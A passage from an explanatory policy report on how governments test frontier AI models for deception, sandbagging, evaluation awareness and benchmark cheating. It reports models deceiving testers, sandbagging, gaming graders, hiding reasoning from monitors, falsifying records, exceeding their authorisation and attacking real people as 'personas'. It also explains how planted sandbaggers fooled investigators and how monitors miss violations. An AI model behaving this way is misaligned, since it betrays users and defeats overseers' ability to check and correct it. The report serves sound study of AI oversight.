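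To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, the institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs. The institute also counted how often models created fake identities, a more direct measure of deception. Opus 4.8 did this in 27% of its runs, and might have gone further if most of those runs hadn't reached the limit on how much text the model can handle.

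### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show testers why it held back. In the 100 hacking challenges, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. But Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles. Testers who only counted attacks would have missed this difference, and a more skilled model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack.

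Developers don't always give testers a model's full reasoning. Souly and colleagues had it for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. By the November 2026 investigation, the institute had it for every model it analysed, including OpenAI's.

Even full reasoning can mislead testers, as Anthropic found when its monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's violations.

Reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what its reasoning contained and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, so the company thinks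 the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These tests measured whether Astra could hide its behaviour when told to, not whether it tends to. But they do make innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring. The news outlet Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

Apollo Research also tested Astra. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post criticising OpenAI's launch claims, Apollo caught the model falsifying data labels in a simulated research task 0.17% of the time. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable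 in every setting.

### Finding planted sandbaggers

Sandbagging could undermine any capability test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether investigators could detect it. The researchers came from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or do badly on certain tests, unless they received a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were not trained to sandbag, but the team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The investigators, a second team of three or four people, then had to identify the sandbagging models.

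The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one sandbagger but missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. This time they got two right, the sandbagger they had missed and one of the models that wasn't sandbagging, but they misclassified the sandbagger they had identified before. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

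Reading the models' answers failed because one sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The investigators also suspected an innocent model that was a copy of the weak model they were using for comparison, padded to look larger. They had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate. Trying different prompts also failed, because seemingly irrelevant prompts could raise an innocent model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

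The investigators used probes, which are simple statistical detectors, to measure a model's internal activity. They recorded the numbers inside the model while it played honest and dishonest characters, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. During a test, the probe could then score the model's activity for signs of dishonesty.

The probes gave one sandbagger clearly raised scores on many tests, which was probably the best evidence the investigators had before they could train the models. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives and didn't work on the other sandbagger, so the investigators didn't rely on them.

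Once they could train the models, the investigators gave each one a single correct worked answer from a test, trained it on that answer, and measured its score again. A sandbagger's score should jump, but an innocent model can also improve with training:

increase in score = ability the model was hiding + improvement from the training itself

Testers can measure only the total gain in a model's score, which may include improvement unrelated to sandbagging. On a set of hacking challenges, the second sandbagger scored 13 percentage points higher with the password. In an analysis after the contest, training it on a single example raised its score by about 35 points, so roughly 22 of those didn't come from the planted sandbagging. During the contest, the investigators ran out of time to try this training on tasks that involve tools, which is partly why they cleared the model. An innocent model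 gained 10 points on a science test, and they continued to accuse it.

Training did bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers on the tests it covered. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't prove there was any. This should be enough for a government that mainly wants to know how well a model can hack, provided the developer lets testers train the model. Training is harder to use for open-ended work such as research, where testers may have no correct answer to train the model on.

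The contest shows that a malicious developer could fool capable testers. It is weaker evidence about models that might start sandbagging on their own. Such a model might have to reason about when to underperform, and testers could look for that reasoning, but it might also resist further training in ways the planted models did not. In an easier practice round, where the sandbagging was less well disguised, the investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models and didn't wrongly flag any others.

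### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some internal tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorisation without checking first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* added that the model used external tools and services without asking permission.

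The public evidence is limited. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal's report didn't name the evaluations, and none of the coverage gave scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was or how OpenAI distinguished deception from careless reporting.

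OpenAI's decision is still decent evidence that the problem was serious, because the company gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to keep working when it meets obstacles while staying within its limits. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks might also reward it for falsely claiming to have finished them, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

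The company planned to keep the same base model for future versions and train it further by rewarding correct behaviour. Better test scores after such training would be hard to interpret because, as in the study of o3, the model might have become more honest or just better at passing honesty tests.

### The role-play objection

Language models learn from a lot of fiction, including stories about scheming machines. A test that gives a model a goal, a threat and a conveniently placed secret memo looks like the start of such a story, and the model may be continuing the plot. If so, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to how it would behave in real use.

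Some UK AISI researchers have made a related criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare 1970s attempts to teach apes language with research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, for example, later showed that many of his signs copied ones his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues want research on scheming to avoid these mistakes.

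UK AISI's own tests show how a scenario can become contrived. Souly and colleagues told the AI model running their scenarios to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to solve pupils' homework for them rather than teach them. The testers ran some scenarios without this instruction to see what difference it made.

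An agent with real tools can do harm even if it is just playing a role. In July 2026, Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found signs that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, although that traffic was real work.

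This is a good answer to the claim that role-play makes the tests irrelevant, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur outside the tests. A model might act out a story in an obviously dramatic test and never do anything similar in routine work such as checking invoices.

Testers have also responded to some of the criticism by running better experiments. In recent studies, UK AISI counts results over hundreds of runs, compares versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, and has people check the AI judges. It also publishes results when it finds no sabotage.

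The sceptics have a stronger case against the word "scheming", which suggests that a model has a hidden aim of its own and plans to achieve it. In most of the evidence so far, models hid or misreported things to finish tasks that people gave them. Apollo Research and OpenAI partly allowed for this by measuring covert actions, which they treated only as a proxy for scheming. "Deception", as defined here, fits the evidence better, and even without scheming it is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's account of its work.

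### Which governments have published tests

UK AISI appears to be the only government body that has published a substantial set of deception tests. Several of these tests covered Anthropic models before release, and the institute has since tested more of OpenAI's models. These studies provide no evidence about models from Google or xAI.

CAISI has not announced a deception test, but it may have run some without publishing them. Neither the European Commission nor the international network appears to have published a deception test.

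Taylor and colleagues have publicly released the models from the sandbagging contest. Testers at any of these bodies could start by using those models to check whether their own methods catch a model known to be sandbagging.

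## Can results be trusted if a model recognises or games the test?

Apollo Research put little weight on GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, casts doubt on any test of how a model behaves when it has a choice. Results can also mislead if the model cheats by raising its score without doing the task, or if the failure that worries testers is too rare to appear in the number of runs they can do.

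### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it the record of a conversation, or of an agent at work, and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 records from 61 sources and nine leading models. They scored each model by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every pair correctly scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' records.

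Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 records. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Li and colleagues also found flaws in the method. Questions that reveal one model's awareness can work badly on another, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model was also more likely to judge a record to be real use if a Claude model had produced it, so the choice of records can change the ranking. Asking the question may itself prompt the model to consider whether it is being tested, and nobody has checked whether models answer honestly. The researchers treat the score as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to notice a test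 unprompted.

Testers can also read a model's reasoning for remarks about tests. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus suggested during a task that someone had inserted an odd passage to see whether it was paying attention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about tests in up to a third of its runs in Apollo Research's scheming tests, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

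Testers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, breaks the results down by turn, meaning each step in a conversation. Internal signs of awareness appeared without any written remark in 6.5% of turns and with one in 0.3%. If the internal signs were right, testers who read only the model's words would have missed the awareness in about 22 of every 23 of these turns. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

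### The newest figures

Anthropic's latest internal measure is the share of test records in which a model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. An AI judge scores each record from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counts those that score 6 or more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports shares of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

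The output of the company's newest models also includes more remarks about possibly being tested than that of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because the 43% figure is equally compatible with awareness making the model more careful or less careful.

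The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI says its models get better at recognising tests with each generation. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 learned to reason about tests from training that was meant only to improve its abilities.

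Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model voiced awareness of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but Anthropic's automated audit suggested the opposite, and the company thought the audit was wrong.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model had so often voiced awareness of being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

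### Why awareness matters more for propensity tests

Knowing that it is being tested usually has little effect on a model's result in a capability test, because the knowledge doesn't make the model more capable. The result can still be wrong if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) or uses the knowledge to cheat, though testers can counter sandbagging with further training. Awareness can also change the result of a propensity test, which measures how a model tends to behave. The model may behave well only because it is being tested, as a person who finds a wallet may hand it in only because someone is watching.

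Some models change their choices when they think they are being watched. Researchers in India gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, then told them that their answers might or might not be monitored. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when they expected monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only 5 of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' saying they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

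Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, although people usually worry about the opposite. OpenAI found this in November 2026, when Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they heed warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

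The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to heed warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attempt to hijack them. The researchers matched the test and real cases only approximately, and the confusing cases may also have been harder.

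A model may also behave worse because it believes that nothing real is at stake, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked people it described as simulated. Since believing it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse, testers can't correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin to their results.

### Changing a model's awareness

To learn how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic weakened the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that represents being in a test, then reran its behavioural tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Anthropic gives two possible explanations, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse,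 in which case that suspicion would protect against real misuse too.

The altered model misbehaved more than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a passage from Anthropic's report in a discussion thread started by Ivanov. Random changes to the model's activity had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come from disturbing the model alone. But the deliberate alteration reduced what the model wrote about tests more reliably than it reduced awareness the model didn't voice, so a method that removed more of that awareness might have had a larger effect.

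Testers without access to a model's internals can instead tell it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence saying so to a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one task and one added sentence. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate in an obvious test would be weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

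### CAISI's review of cheating

CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past agent tests for cheating, and published the results in late 2025. It found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer. In grader gaming, the model produces something that the automatic scoring accepts even though it hasn't done the task. The table shows the share of records in which NIST attributed a success to cheating.

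| Test | What the model has to do | Kind of cheating | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking challenges | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Exploit a specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

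On CVE-Bench, the models cheated by scoring successes without exploiting the intended flaw. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because CAISI could count only the cases it found. Agents are particularly prone to cheating because, as NIST points out, tools such as code and internet access give them many unintended ways to solve a task.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to needless precautions if the test measures a dangerous skill. If a high score means the model is safe, cheating may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

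### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating rates of a few per cent barely change an average, but a model that cheats often can make a test useless. METR found this in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR bases its time horizons on a 50% chance of success, rather than the 80% UK AISI uses. Its test set has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

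The model cheated more, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

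The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. METR's earlier results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so a gap that size represents more than a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR excluded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

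Each way of counting cheated attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding loopholes is also a skill, which matters if the hazard is hacking. METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

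### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model neither recognises the test nor cheats, and testers see no violations at all. The true rate might still be above zero. If the model breaks a rule in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p they can't rule out is the solution to:

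(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Highest rate that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In UK AISI's runs of July 2026, five models stayed within their limits in all 44 runs between them. By this rule, their combined rate of going outside those limits could still have been almost 7%, so it may have been no lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went outside its limits in 3% of runs. Apollo Research caught Astra falsifying data labels 0.17% of the time. A tester with 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once.

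Even low violation rates matter because people use these models so much. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and broke a security limit in 1 of every 10,000, they would commit about 100 violations a day. But 30,000 runs is far more than testers can manage for long tasks. If each run cost as much and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range, the 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years of computer time, though testers could do many at once.

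### When real use differs from the test

The 3/n rule applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand braking tests on dry roads without a failure would show that a car's brakes rarely fail on dry roads, but not how often they fail on ice.

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently in tests than in use. Suppose testers see 100 clean runs, but the model recognised the test in 80 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 20 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3/20, or 15%, instead of 3%. If the model recognised the test every time, the runs would set no limit.

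Repeating one scenario has a similar weakness, because 30,000 runs of a flight-booking task don't test what an agent does with a company's payroll. Short runs also miss violations that happen late in a task.

Testers can learn more from fewer runs by choosing situations that are likely to provoke a violation. If such a situation arises in a fraction f of real tasks, and the model breaks the rule in a fraction q of those, it breaks the rule in f × q of all tasks. Suppose f is 1 in 1,000. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, q has to be below 10%, which about 30 runs without a violation would establish. But testers rarely know f, and the calculation leaves out every dangerous situation that nobody thought to test.

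OpenAI uses auditing agents with a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour by models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. Because the agents deliberately look for such cases, their findings can prove that a problem exists but not how common it is.

### Tests drawn from real use

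Developers can build tests from anonymised records of real work. In one version, they take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Tests built from such records are harder to recognise and closer to real use, but they do little about cheating.

Even these tests aren't fully realistic. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the original model's style still affected how real it looked. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tools can reveal a test built from real conversations, and that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests.

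Using people's conversations also intrudes on their privacy, even without names attached. Governments depend on developers for these conversations, because public collections probably don't match what any company's users do. Giving agents access to the live internet would make tests even more realistic, but in July 2026 UK AISI's agents used it to attack real people.

### Unpublished questions and closed loopholes

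Keeping test questions secret guards against solution contamination, because the model can't find the answers online or learn them in training. It doesn't prevent grader gaming, and a model may recognise a secret test as easily as a published one. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing a representative part of a test and keeping the rest private.

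CAISI also recommends hidden scoring checks and limits on internet access. It runs its programming tests fully offline, while agents in its hacking tests may install software and visit approved websites. But a real attacker can use the whole internet, so these limits may make a model look less capable than it is.

Rules that are too strict can have the same effect. CAISI previously told models not to look up any more information about the flaw they were meant to exploit, although a human researcher would often download and study the program's source code. It now lets models do this but forbids them from looking up published analyses of the flaw.

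### Reviewing full records

The record of what an agent did often shows cheating, even when the final score looks normal. It also includes any remarks the model made about being tested. People can't read every record, so CAISI has several AI reviewers flag suspicious runs, which people then check. The reviewers made fewer mistakes when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for.

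Reviewing test records takes staff time, and reviewers can be too trusting. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation. Publishing the records lets outsiders catch mistakes too. After people discovered a loophole in SWE-bench, they could check published records to see how much it had affected the rankings. Publication is often impossible, however, because tests or commercial information must be kept secret.

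CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is occasional and automatically marking them as failures when it is frequent. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that this choice can greatly affect the outcome. Even if testers caught every instance of cheating, they wouldn't know whether the model would have solved those tasks honestly.

### Access to the model's internals

Only this remedy lets testers detect awareness that never appears in a model's text, and it also lets them check whether reducing awareness changes behaviour. Testers still need more runs when violations are rare. The methods are also uncertain, as the two explanations for Opus 4.6's behaviour show.

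For closed models, outsiders need the developer to provide this access or run the experiments for them. Developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse, and access often comes with conditions. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says the company's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

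METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a traditional test before release can settle whether that has happened, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

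### Monitoring after release

Real use provides far more runs than any test, under exactly the conditions that matter. Monitoring it is therefore the best way to find rare violations and differences between tests and real use. But the 3/n rule counts only what the monitor can see. If a monitor catches a fraction d of violations and flags none in n tasks, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

A million tasks with no flags would put the limit at about 1 in 330,000 if the monitor caught everything. If the monitor caught only 1%, roughly the share of Mythos 5's actions that Anthropic's monitor flagged, the limit would be about 1 in 3,300.

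Monitoring also means inspecting what users do, and it finds problems only once they can affect people. Developers can reduce that risk by using a model internally first. OpenAI found one problem this way. A user had asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it thought the request covered them too. Developers cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

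## What does a wider range of tests demand of governments, and who acts on the results?

Looking inside a model, repeating a test thousands of times and monitoring real use all take money, skilled people and the developer's cooperation. So does testing for each hazard a government adds. A team that tests for hacking already has security specialists and simulated networks, but these do little to show whether a beginner could grow a virus with a model's help or whether a model lies about its work.

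### What each hazard requires

Published tests give a rough idea of the resources needed. Agencies rarely disclose which jobs need a security clearance, so the clearance column is partly inference.

| Hazard | Staff | Clearances | Facilities | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Security specialists, range builders | For classified benchmarks and secret knowledge of attackers | Simulated networks | Version with hacking filters off | Five months to build Zero Energy, four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it |
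| Biological and chemical misuse | Biologists, chemists, trial statisticians | For work that draws on past weapons programmes | A working laboratory for hands-on trials | Version with refusals and filters off | Eight weeks of laboratory work in the 2025 trial |
| Defeated safeguards | Skilled attackers, subject experts to check answers | For some weapons topics | Ordinary computers | The exact product, with its filters on | From minutes to more than seven hours per attack, months if the developer makes repairs between rounds |
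| Hijacked agents | Attackers who know both AI and ordinary software | Seldom | Simulated mailboxes and websites | The agent with all its tools | Varies, since testers need new attacks for each model |
| Agents that break security limits on their own | Task designers, reviewers of long records | Seldom | A simulated internet with live monitoring | Full records and reasoning, with and without filters | Long runs, repeated dozens or hundreds of times |
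| Deception | Specialists in model behaviour, statisticians | Seldom, but staff see developers' secrets | Simulated workplaces, computing power for training | Full reasoning, internal activity, permission to train the model | 240 person-hours for five models in the sandbagging contest |

Test runs can be cheap. The 23 runs in which the two Astra models solved Zero Energy used about $7,000 worth of tokens, based on the median costs Mathur gives. Building the range took five months, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that UK AISI had planned to use it for several more months. The models solved it straight away, so the builders already have to work on a harder version.

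Adding biology questions to a cyber programme might take a few weeks, but testing how much a model helps people with laboratory work takes much more effort. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 volunteers and was still too small to detect a modest effect. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, so an eight-week trial couldn't finish in time. Governments could instead run regular trials on released models to learn which quicker tests best predict real help.

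Deception tests need less equipment but more trust from the developer. The 240 person-hours in the sandbagging contest would take a team of four a week and a half, well within 30 days. But even when the investigators could train the models, they classified only two of the five correctly. Hiring more people wouldn't solve this, because the methods are immature and the most promising ones require the developer to let outsiders train the model. A government that adds deception to its list is therefore also taking on research into how to test for it.

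### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, or six or seven for each hazard in the table, with nothing left for a laboratory. CAISI stretches its budget by borrowing experts from other agencies and working with companies, as it did with Scale AI on the DualChem chemistry test.

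OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An administration can currently reorganise or close CAISI without asking Congress. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

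CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation in July, according to a report from Taiwan, TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since been acting director alongside his main job. A center without a permanent director can still run tests already planned, but it will find it harder to negotiate access with companies or start a multi-year programme on a new hazard.

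Britain's government, by contrast, announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $160 million, or 16 times CAISI's current annual budget, though AFP doesn't say over what period it will be spent.

The same package pays for the AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution will come as credits for using their models. The lab is meant to use AI to detect and track biological threats, but the government has published few details of how it will work. The lab may never test models before release, so its funding shouldn't count towards Britain's testing capacity yet.

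A well-funded tester may still lack independence. A lab that relies on free use of two companies' models has a reason to stay on good terms with both. People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Neither fact shows that anyone has softened a result, but both are reasons to publish enough detail for outsiders to check the results.

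### Who CAISI answers to

Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

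A White House official defended the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This concern is reasonable, because testers who find that a model can break into hospital computer systems need to reach someone who can act within hours. Supporters also think the change could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

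Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. But an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI has a motive to play down bad results, and it could do so unnoticed if the results stay secret.

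The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI, and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned. Soon afterwards Cairncross, one of the arrangement's two managers, left the administration. Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, according to Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026). It is unclear whether she will also take on his role at CAISI.

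On 24 November, 16 days after the Associated Press story, CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. So the halt in publishing wasn't total, and the guide's subject suggests that CAISI's interest extends beyond hacking. But a guide to measuring uplift doesn't show the public how any particular model performed, which members of Congress had been asking about since August.

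### The American request to test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, then still led by Cairncross. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies".

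Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, offering it only to a set of American organisations while it coordinated wider access with the US government. Politico reported the request two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American government networks, and officials would want to repair those before anyone else could look for them. But UK AISI is an ally's security body that restricts each test to a named list of staff, so giving it a model is much less risky than releasing the model to customers. Testing in sequence also leaves UK AISI short of time, and it would have no chance to test before release if the American review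 took the full 30 days and the company launched straight afterwards.

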